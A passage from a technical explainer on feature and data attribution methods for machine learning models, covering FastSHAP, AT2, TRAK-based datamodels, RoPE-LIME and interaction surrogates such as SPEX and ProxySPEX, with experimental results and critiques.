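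Here f(x, z) is the model output for input x under mask z, f(x, 0) is the output with every feature removed, and φ_i(x) is the explainer's estimate for feature i. The masks follow the Shapley kernel. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw an input, a class and a mask.
2. Let the explainer estimate the Shapley values for that input and class.
3. Optionally shift the estimates equally so that they add up to the total effect.
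4. Add up the estimates for the features that the mask keeps, and compare the sum with the model's actual change in output.
5. Adjust the explainer's weights to reduce the squared difference.

The training data contains no Shapley values, which would take a lot of computation to obtain. A single mask provides little information about one input, but the explainer can combine evidence from similar inputs. For tabular data, Jethani and colleagues used 32 to 64 masks per input at a time, in complementary pairs. They prove that if the estimates are constrained to add up to the total effect and the explainer minimises this loss exactly, it outputs the true Shapley values. A real explainer has limited capacity and limited training data, so it will not reach that minimum.

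The FastSHAP paper measured how far each method's estimates were from the values KernelSHAP gives when run to convergence, using three tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features. KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations to become as accurate as one pass of FastSHAP's explainer, or between 250 and 1,000 with paired masks. The best competing method, a paired permutation method, needed 200 to 500. However, FastSHAP's error is fixed once training ends, while the other methods keep improving with more masks. Sampling masks is therefore still the better choice for a user who needs very accurate values for one case.

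Computing the true Shapley values for images required too much computation, so Jethani and colleagues tested the rankings of 196 super-pixels. They removed the highest-ranked super-pixels first and measured how often the predicted class stayed the same as more were removed. The exclusion score is the area under the resulting curve. The inclusion score is calculated the same way, but by adding the highest-ranked super-pixels first. The table compares FastSHAP with a version of KernelSHAP that handles missing pixels in the same way. Each cell gives the result for CIFAR-10 first, then for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

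| Measure | FastSHAP | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion score (lower is better) | 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.54 / 0.61 |
| Inclusion score (higher is better) | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.86 / 0.82 |
| Training time, minutes | 694 / 146 | 362 / 73 |
| Time to explain 1,000 images, minutes | 0.04 / 0.04 | 460 / 586 |

KernelSHAP also requires training in this comparison because both it and FastSHAP use an extra model that predicts the classifier's output from the visible pixels. FastSHAP takes longer to train, but it makes up the extra time after explaining about 720 CIFAR-10 images or 125 Imagenette images.

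The accuracy results are mixed, and neither score measures the distance to the true Shapley values. KernelSHAP ran with default settings and its explanations were visibly noisy, so FastSHAP's better exclusion scores may partly reflect that noise. The scores also come from a separate model trained on partly hidden images, not from the classifier being explained.

### AT2: attention weights as a shortcut

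A language model already computes something that resembles an attribution. Each of its attention heads assigns weights to the earlier tokens when it processes the next one. A simple average over all heads is unreliable, as the tests of ContextCite showed. AT2 (Attribution with Attention), by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, instead learns how much to rely on each head. The score of unit i is

$$w_i=\sum_{h}\theta_h A_h(i),$$

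where A_h(i) is the attention that head h pays to the unit's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the response, and θ_h is a learned coefficient. The θ_h are the same for every prompt, so a new prompt needs no new regression.

To learn the θ_h, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 examples, about 64,000 forward passes in total. They adjusted the θ_h to maximise the correlation between the sums of scores and the log-odds of the response. Scoring a new response takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even when the software has to recompute the attention weights. After about 2,000 responses, the total computation, including training, falls below that of fitting a new surrogate to 32 masks each time.

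Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on 400 examples from each dataset. It performed about as well as separate surrogates fitted to many masks, both at predicting the effects of random ablations and at finding the five most important units. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for sentences.

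Another test used the scores to discard less important passages before the model answered questions from HotpotQA. AT2 improved the answers more than surrogates fitted to 32 masks did. A learned method can beat direct regression because 32 masks leave a lot of sampling error, whereas the θ_h are learned from all 64,000 runs.

AT2's scores have no natural scale, because multiplying all of them by ten leaves the correlation unchanged. They can rank sets of units, but predicting the log-odds after a removal also requires a few ablations of the same prompt to estimate a scale and an intercept.

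The attention weights also come only from the intact prompt and, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge, miss interactions between tokens. If a document states a fact twice and the model attends to only one mention, AT2 may give the other a score near zero, although random ablations at 50% would show that both matter. Attention also contributes to the whole distribution over next tokens. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, so a sentence about dogs may get a high score for the answer "cat".

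### DsDm: gradients instead of retraining

Sharing networks makes datamodels affordable for CIFAR-10, but not for the 217 million passages of web text that Engstrom and colleagues considered in DsDm. They put the cost of direct regression at thousands of training runs or more. TRAK, the method they used instead, replaces the network with a simpler model whose coefficients have a formula:

1. Train a network on the full dataset.
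2. Approximate its output as a linear function of its weights, close to their trained values.
3. Treat training as a logistic regression in which the inputs for each example are the gradients of its output with respect to those weights.
4. Calculate the approximate effect of leaving each example out of that logistic regression.

Write u(x) for the gradient of the output on example x, U for the matrix whose rows are the gradients of all training examples, and q_i for the probability that the network gives to the correct label of training example i. In its basic form, the estimated coefficient of example i for a target x is

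$$w_i=u(x)^{\top}(U^{\top}U)^{-1}u(x_i)\,(1-q_i).$$

A training example gets a large coefficient if the network doesn't already predict it confidently and its gradient resembles the target's, after discounting directions that are common in the training data. TRAK compresses the gradients so that the matrix used for this discounting is small enough to invert.

Engstrom and colleagues used four language models, each with 125 million parameters and trained on 84 billion tokens. Computing a gradient for every passage requires a pass over about 222 billion more tokens per model. All four models together therefore take roughly as much computation as 15 training runs, not counting the computation needed to compress the gradients. They can store the gradients, so scoring the same passages for another task takes almost no additional computation.

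The formula approximates leave-one-out effects, whereas the original datamodels average over masks that remove half the data. Engstrom and colleagues then use the coefficients to choose a small part of the corpus, which amounts to predicting the effect of removing nearly everything else. The derivation does not guarantee that the sum of leave-one-out effects predicts the effect of such a large removal.

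They tested the method by using coefficients averaged over three target tasks to select training text for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Its average performance across 15 benchmarks matched that of a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on randomly chosen text with twice the computation. The selection was therefore useful, even though the coefficients came from models a tenth the size of the 1.3-billion-parameter model. But this result doesn't show how close the coefficients are to those from direct regression, because a method can choose good data even if it gets the size of every effect wrong.

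### RoPE-LIME: running the masks on another model

Some language models are available only through a paid interface that charges for every masked prompt and may not return the probabilities needed for a regression. RoPE-LIME, by Picov and Goru, queries such a closed model once to get its answer. It then runs a smaller open model on masked versions of the prompt and records how much each mask changes the probabilities that the open model gives to that fixed answer. A weighted linear regression on these changes produces the scores. The experiments used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini as the closed model and Qwen-8B as the open one.

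Picov and Goru compared this with gSMILE, an earlier adaptation of LIME that sends every masked prompt to the closed model and compares the generated texts. Both methods used 60 masks on each of 50 short questions, so RoPE-LIME replaced about 60 closed-model calls per question with one. Picov and Goru labelled the five most influential words in each question by hand. RoPE-LIME's average AUC for identifying them was 0.56, compared with 0.43 for gSMILE and an expected 0.5 for random scores. RoPE-LIME also records probabilities instead of comparing texts and weights the masks differently, so the gain can't be attributed to the change of model.

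More importantly, the test never deletes sentences from the prompt of gpt-4o-mini, the closed model, to check the scores. Hand labels reflect what people consider important, and the scores describe how Qwen-8B uses the prompt. If gpt-4o-mini learned a fact in training but Qwen-8B needs the document to state it, the sentence containing that fact would get a high score even though deleting it wouldn't change gpt-4o-mini's answer. Picov and Goru conclude that faithful explanations don't require repeated calls to the closed model, but their experiments don't establish this.

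Their final scores are also absolute values scaled to add up to 1. A sentence that supports the answer can therefore get the same score as one that counts against it. The sum of the scores for a set of sentences also doesn't predict the effect of removing those sentences.

### Why fresh ablations are still necessary

The stability checks described for LIME detect sampling error, but they can't detect approximation error in a trained explainer, because it gives the same values for the same input every time, even when they are wrong. Detecting approximation error requires ablating the original model and comparing the results with the predictions.

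Testing every prediction would defeat the purpose of avoiding new regressions, since running 32 test masks takes as many forward passes as a ContextCite regression. A sample is enough to measure typical accuracy. For AT2, testing 100 prompts with 32 masks each would take 3,200 forward passes, 5% as many as its training. If the true correlation for a prompt is 0.7, an estimate from 32 masks has a standard error of about 0.09, so the test would also reveal prompts on which the method fails badly. The sample should come from prompts that users send, because a learned method may do worse on inputs unlike its training data.

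Testing gradient estimates of datamodels requires retraining networks on random subsets of the training data, but the same networks can be used for every target. Fifty retrained small models would test the coefficients for thousands of targets, although the errors in the test would again be correlated. With a closed model that returns only text, the user can delete the highest-scoring sentences, ask for the answer several times, and count how often it changes.

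When a single prediction matters enough to justify running new masks, the learned coefficients can still help. The user can subtract the predictions of these coefficients from the recorded outputs, fit a LASSO regression to the remainder, and add the two sets of coefficients together. The penalty then pulls each coefficient towards its learned value instead of zero, so a few dozen masks are needed only to correct errors in the learned values. With ordinary least squares and enough masks to determine the coefficients, the subtraction would make no difference, because the summed coefficients would be the same as those fitted directly to the recorded outputs.

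## Surrogates with interaction terms

All the surrogates so far have one coefficient per unit. Reducing the error from interactions requires extra terms for groups of units. A thousand units form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. At ten masks per coefficient, fitting a coefficient for every pair by ordinary least squares would require about five million masks.

If few of the terms matter, LASSO needs far fewer masks. By the earlier rule of 2s ln n, finding 50 relevant terms takes about 700 masks when the candidates are 1,000 single units, and about 1,900 when they also include every pair and triple. But the software still has to store a column for each candidate, so 2,000 masks and 166 million candidates make a table of more than 300 billion entries. To avoid this, one can either work with few units or search for the important terms without listing every candidate.

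### Adding pairs to the weighted regression

With few units, the pairs can simply go into the regression:

$$g(z)=b+\sum_i w_i z_i+\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}z_iz_j.$$

The product z_i z_j is 1 only when both units are present. For an AND of two units, the single-unit coefficients are 0 and the pair coefficient is 1. For an OR, the single-unit coefficients are 1 and the pair coefficient is −1. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are 1/2 for every unit in both cases, so they don't distinguish AND from OR, but the pair coefficient does.

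*Faith-Shap* (2022) uses the Shapley kernel to fit a linear formula with interaction terms, each containing up to a chosen number of units. The formula must be exact for the full and the empty mask. If every term is limited to one unit, the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. The paper proves that no other weighting of the masks satisfies interaction versions of four axioms. These require that scores add when outputs are added, interchangeable units get equal scores, units without effect get zero, and all scores sum to the total effect.

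The coefficients depend on the largest interactions the formula includes. If an output is 1 when three units are all present and 0 otherwise, a formula that stops at pairs gives each pair 1/2 and each unit −1/6, even though adding a unit never lowers the output. The negative coefficients offset the pair terms, which are too large when only two of the three units are present. Once the formula includes triples, the single and pair coefficients are all 0 and the triple gets 1.

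An older measure, the *Shapley interaction index*, gives a pair the same score wherever the formula stops. It averages

$$f(S\cup\{i,j\})-f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S\cup\{j\})+f(S)$$

over sets S of other units, with every set size weighted equally. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, showed how to estimate it by regression, one order at a time. The method first fits the Shapley values and then fits the pairs to what they leave unexplained. The proof covers pairs. For larger groups, the method rests on conjectures that the researchers checked numerically.

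When the formula includes pairs, each unit's own score becomes its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pair scores. In one KernelSHAP-IQ example, a neural network predicts the price of a house in San Francisco. The Shapley values of longitude and latitude are both positive. With pairs included, the latitude score falls almost to zero and most of the credit goes to the pair, since the two coordinates together locate the house. In a film review containing "never forget", "forget" alone counts against a positive verdict, but the pair counts strongly in favour.

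*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) uses the extra terms only to make Shapley values more accurate. It fits a polynomial, then divides each group's coefficient equally among the group's members. Paired masks already account for all pairs of features, so the extra terms help only from triples up. The tests covered 15 problems with 8 to 101 features and used up to 20,000 masks. Triples gave the best results on five problems with 8 to 30 features, but the gains were modest at 60 features or more. With 101 features there are 166,650 triples, and the regression could include only a few of them.

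### SPEX: collapsing terms and telling them apart

*SPEX* (Spectral Explainer) avoids listing every candidate interaction by assuming that a few Fourier terms, each involving few units, account for most of the output. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) supports the first part of this assumption, finding in tests on language models that a small fraction of the interactions were large and the vast majority were close to zero.

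An invented example, adapted from one in the paper, shows how the search works. A film review has four units: (1) "Her acting", (2) "never", (3) "fails" and (4) "to impress". Its sentiment score is 4 when "never" and "fails" are both present or both missing, and −2 when only one remains. If x_i is +1 when unit i is kept and −1 when it is removed, the score is 1 + 3x₂x₃. A linear surrogate fitted to masks that remove half the units gives every unit a coefficient of zero.

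Two switches, a and b, each +1 or −1, can control the four units if x₁ = a, x₂ = b, x₃ = ab and x₄ = a. The switches have four settings, which produce four masks.

| a | b | Mask | Text that remains | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 1 1 1 | Her acting never fails to impress | 4 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 0 0 1 | Her acting to impress | 4 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 1 0 0 | never | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 0 1 0 | fails | −2 |

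The score, as a function of the switches, has only four Fourier coefficients. The constant is (4 + 4 − 2 − 2)/4 = 1, the coefficient of a is (4 + 4 + 2 + 2)/4 = 3, and those of b and ab are 0. The 16 Fourier terms of the four units fall into four buckets. The bucket for a holds x₁, x₄, x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃x₄, which all equal a in the four masks, so the coefficient 3 could belong to any of them.

To find out which, we can run the four masks again with unit 2 reversed, keeping it where it was removed and removing it where it was kept. This changes the sign of every term that contains unit 2 and leaves the other terms unchanged. The scores are now −2, −2, 4 and 4, and the coefficient of a is −3, so the term contains unit 2. Reversing unit 1 instead leaves the coefficient at 3, so the term doesn't contain unit 1. If the bucket has only one large term, it must be x₂x₃. The search took 12 runs, whereas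 running every possible mask would take 16.

The saving is much larger with more units. In its main experiments, SPEX used eight switches, which give 256 masks and 256 buckets, and tied the units to the switches at random in three independent ways. SPEX reverses chosen groups of units, and the sign shows whether the term contains an odd or even number of units from the group. With 1,000 units, 55 groups are enough to identify any term of up to five units, whereas reversing one unit at a time would take 1,000 shifts. The total is 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs, including the unshifted masks.

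The groups come from a BCH code, a standard way of adding check bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors. Here the message is the list of units in the term, and the signs are its check bits. Noise from small coefficients in the same bucket can flip a sign. The basic decoder is certain to succeed if the number of wrong signs plus the number of units in the term is at most five, so it is guaranteed to recover a pair despite three wrong signs, but a five-unit term only if every sign is right. SPEX improves on this decoder by treating signs as less reliable when the values behind them are close to zero.

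Two large terms in the same bucket corrupt each other's signs, so SPEX ties the units to the switches in three different arrangements. Terms that share a bucket under one arrangement usually fall into different buckets under another. After decoding a term, SPEX subtracts it from every bucket it falls into and tries those buckets again, since a bucket that held two large terms may now hold only one. If the output has too many large terms, most buckets still hold more than one and the method fails.

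### What SPEX gained over linear surrogates

The tests used DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, on film reviews and a Llama model with three billion parameters on questions from DROP and HotpotQA. The table gives the share of variance that each surrogate explained on 10,000 fresh masks, averaged over examples. The linear surrogate is a ridge regression on masks that remove half the units. The pairs column shows the same regression with a term added for every pair of units, which was feasible only for short inputs.

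| Task | Units | Linear | All pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 0.63 | – | 0.82 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.44 | – | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
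| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

SPEX used at least 16,128 masks per example, and the other methods were given the same number. For the shortest inputs, that is more than 1,400 masks per unit, so sampling error can't explain the linear score of 0.38 on HotpotQA. Interactions must account for most of the variation there. This is among the clearest evidence that a linear surrogate can be badly wrong about a language model. The SPEX score of 1.00 on the shortest reviews is less impressive, because 14 words have only 16,384 possible masks and the fit had probably covered most of them.

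Some of the interactions on HotpotQA may come from how the experiment recorded the output. The surrogates predicted the log-probability of a short answer, which can't rise above 0. In the earlier example with two sentences that each add 3 to the log-odds, deleting one sentence lowers the log-probability by 0.12, but deleting both lowers it by 1.31. Repeating the comparison with log-odds would show how much of SPEX's advantage remains. The experiment also replaced ablated sentences with a marker for unknown text instead of deleting them, which may have distorted the model's output when half the context was missing.

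For medium-sized inputs, listing the pairs worked about as well as SPEX and was slightly better on HotpotQA contexts of 32 to 63 sentences. The SPEX paper suggests running LASSO directly on the Fourier terms when the list is manageable, and found this more accurate than regression on products such as z₁z₂. This is probably because different Fourier terms are uncorrelated, whereas z₁z₂ has a correlation of 0.58 with z₁ at 50% ablation. A document of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs, which an ordinary computer can handle easily. By the earlier rule, finding 20 relevant terms among the sentences and pairs would take about 340 masks.

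On long inputs, the SPEX surrogates also had fewer terms than a full linear fit. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, they used about 82 terms on average and explained 71% of the variance, while a linear surrogate with a coefficient for every word explained 59%. On DROP passages of 256 to 511 words, both kinds of surrogate explained less than half the variance.

Even if a surrogate accurately predicts a model's output under random masks, people won't necessarily interpret its terms correctly. On HotpotQA, SPEX's strongest interactions contained more of the sentences that annotators had marked as necessary, compared with those of competing methods. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that these annotations are a flat list, which doesn't record which sentences people think belong together. The annotations can therefore confirm that SPEX found relevant text, but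 not that it grouped the text correctly.

One case study also tested the effect of changing the prompt, a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The three-billion-parameter Llama model was right only 11.8% of the time. SPEX attributed negative effects to many words in the final sentence, which mentions that the reader hasn't stretched and might strain something. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, although the sentence gives another reason not to pull the lever.

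### ProxySPEX: boosted trees as an intermediate model

Tens of thousands of runs per explanation are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* reduces the number by relying on the pattern mentioned earlier, that large coefficients for groups of units usually come with large coefficients for their subsets. To measure this, *ProxySPEX* took the groups with the k largest Fourier coefficients, removed one unit at a time from each, and counted how often the smaller group's coefficient was also among the k largest. The rate averaged above 80% for 20 film reviews and 20 captioned photographs.

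That figure by itself is weak evidence. Removing the only unit from a single-unit term leaves the constant, which is nearly always among the largest coefficients, so single-unit terms nearly always score 100%. If 80% of the terms were single units, the rate would be at least 80% even if none of the pairs' members had large coefficients. A second measure is more convincing. Nearly every large term can be built up one unit at a time so that each intermediate group also has a large coefficient.

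The pattern makes sense for AND and OR pairs because the single-unit coefficients in their Fourier expansions are as large as the pair coefficient. The score for "never fails" in the toy example is an exception because it has a pair term but no single-unit terms.

Decision trees suit this kind of structure. A tree splits the masks by whether one unit is present, splits each part again by another unit, and so on, then predicts one number for each final part. Boosting fits a small tree, fits each later tree to the remaining errors, and adds up the predictions of hundreds or thousands of trees. Each split has to reduce the error by itself, so a tree usually finds an interacting pair by first splitting on a unit that matters alone.

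ProxySPEX works as follows:

1. Run the model on masks that keep each unit with probability 1/2.
2. Fit boosted trees to the outputs, choosing their depth and number by cross-validation.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees.
4. Keep the largest coefficients, and re-estimate them by regression on the same runs if that improves the cross-validated error.

Step 3 needs no further runs. If K is the expansion of the branch where unit i is present and R the expansion of the branch where it is missing, the two together equal

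$$\frac{K+R}{2}+x_i\,\frac{K-R}{2}.$$

For example, a tree for an AND pair might split on unit 1 and then, if unit 1 is present, on unit 2. The branch where unit 1 is present has the expansion 1/2 + x₂/2, and the other branch is 0. The formula gives a coefficient of 1/4 for each of the constant, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂, which is correct. Applying the formula from the leaves of each tree back to the first split, then adding up the trees, gives the whole surrogate. About 200 coefficients matched the accuracy of the full set.

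The experiments set the number of masks to a multiple of n log₂ n, from two to eight times.

| Task | Units | Fewest masks | Most masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, DROP | 256–512 words | 4,096–9,216 | 16,384–36,864 |
| HotpotQA | 64–128 sentences | 768–1,792 | 3,072–7,168 |
| Captioned photographs | 60–85 image patches and words | 709–1,090 | 2,835–4,358 |

ProxySPEX explained about 15% to 25% more of the variance than LASSO on average, and its lead grew with the number of masks because LASSO stopped improving. SPEX matched LASSO only towards the upper end of these budgets. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX to reach the same accuracy. It was only about three times faster for the sentiment classifier and five times faster for the image model, because fitting thousands of trees also takes time.

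Interaction terms also make it harder to decide which units to remove, because taking those with the largest coefficients is no longer enough. The choice becomes an integer program, a type of optimisation problem that can be very slow to solve but was quick here because the surrogates had few terms. Removing the units chosen with ProxySPEX changed the model's output over 20% more than removing those chosen with LASSO. These removals were deliberate, so the advantage isn't limited to random masks like those used to fit the surrogates.

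The method does worse when groups of units are important but their subsets are not. A test on an artificial output made only of ten random five-unit terms confirmed this. Splitting on any one unit of such a term doesn't reduce the error, so the trees have no basis for choosing a first split. SPEX doesn't have this weakness, because it decodes each term separately.

### Training images and attention heads

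*ProxySPEX* also has case studies on training data and model components, which are less conclusive than the experiments on inputs.

For training data, the researchers reused the 300,000 CIFAR-10 networks that Ilyas and colleagues had each trained with half the images missing. They explained predictions for 60 test images, looking for redundant training images, whose combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and synergistic ones, whose combined effect is larger. The redundant images were near-copies of one another. Some synergistic groups mixed different classes and seemed to mark the boundary between them jointly.

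The examples are plausible, but they don't show how much accuracy a datamodel loses by leaving interactions out. The rule for picking synergistic groups is also a heuristic, as the researchers acknowledge. For one picture of a frog, it selected bird images that were actually redundant, because larger groups containing them also interacted.

Noise seriously limits the detection of interactions. With 300,000 networks and the residual variance of about 1.3 estimated earlier, the measured interaction between two images has a standard error of about 0.008 in the margin. Among 1.25 billion pairs, chance alone would produce apparent interactions of about 0.05. Restricting the search to pairs among 50 images that matter individually lowers this to about 0.03. Weaker interactions could be common and still go undetected.

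For components, the units were the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the output was accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. The researchers fitted LASSO and ProxySPEX to the same 5,000 masks, which took about two and a half hours to run on one H100 processor, and used each surrogate to choose which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, the models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate at every level of pruning, in early, middle and late layers. Interactions accounted for more of the variance in later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

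Two details of the set-up could inflate these interactions. Accuracy counts right answers and ignores the margin, so a removal that weakens an answer without changing it affects accuracy only in combination with other removals. The experiment also scaled up the remaining heads in a layer to compensate for the missing ones, so removing one head changed the strength of all the others in its layer, which creates interactions within layers by construction. The scaling was the same at every depth, though, so it doesn't by itself explain why interactions grew towards the end of the network. With 111 questions, the standard error of a single accuracy figure is between four and five percentage points, so the consistent ordering is stronger evidence than any single gap.

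*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) challenges the need for interaction terms in this setting. It used a linear method to find the five heads of Llama 3.1 8B that matter most for solving grade-school maths problems, then measured accuracy with those heads set to zero. The linear method, with 300 runs over all 1,024 heads, performed comparably to ProxySPEX with 500 runs over only 96 heads.

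The comparison gave ProxySPEX a tenth of the 5,000 runs that its developers had used on 96 heads, so it doesn't show which method is better when more runs are available. The challenge is still fair for the task tested, because a head that matters a great deal usually has a large single-unit coefficient, which a linear fit can find. Choosing dozens of heads to remove together, as in the pruning experiment, depends much more on which heads can replace one another.

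### Costs of the extra terms

The main drawback of interaction terms is usually the number of runs they require. ContextCite explains a response with 32 masks, while the smallest budget in the ProxySPEX experiments was about 700. The extra runs are unnecessary if the user only wants Shapley values. Fumagalli and colleagues note in *PolySHAP* that ProxySPEX estimates these more accurately than KernelSHAP when there are fewer than five masks per unit, but that the two methods are about equally accurate with more.

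Interaction surrogates are also harder to read. For reviews of 8 to 15 words, SPEX used an average of 370 terms, too many to inspect comfortably. The SPEX and ProxySPEX papers both list this as a limitation and call for better ways to display the results.

Researchers also have not agreed on how to score an interaction. The table shows the scores from five definitions for an output that is 1 when four particular units are all present and 0 otherwise. All but the first definition only score terms up to pairs.

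| Definition | Score of each unit | Score of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients of products such as z₁z₂, with groups of every size allowed | 0 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| Shapley interaction index, with adjusted single scores | −0.25 | 0.33 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0 | 0.17 |
| Faith-Banzhaf (equal weight for every mask) | −0.25 | 0.25 |

All five are correct by their own definitions, but a reader who compares scores from two papers without checking their definitions could conclude that one model's interactions are twice as strong as the other's. A short formula converts a fitted Fourier surrogate into any of these scores, so the user can choose a definition afterwards without running the model again.

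Extra terms don't make the surrogate independent of the mask distribution either. In the earlier example of a fact that a document states ten times, only about five of 5,000 masks at 50% ablation would remove every copy. Boosted trees would have almost no examples of the interaction to learn from, and it involves more units than SPEX's decoder can handle. Finding the interaction still requires masks that remove more of the document, or a test that deliberately deletes all ten copies.

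ProxySPEX can be tried on existing ContextCite runs, since both methods use the same kind of masks. Someone with several hundred runs for a document can fit both LASSO and boosted trees to most of them and compare the errors on the rest. If the errors are about equal, the linear surrogate is preferable because it is easier to read. If the trees' error is clearly lower, their largest interaction terms suggest which units to delete separately and then together.
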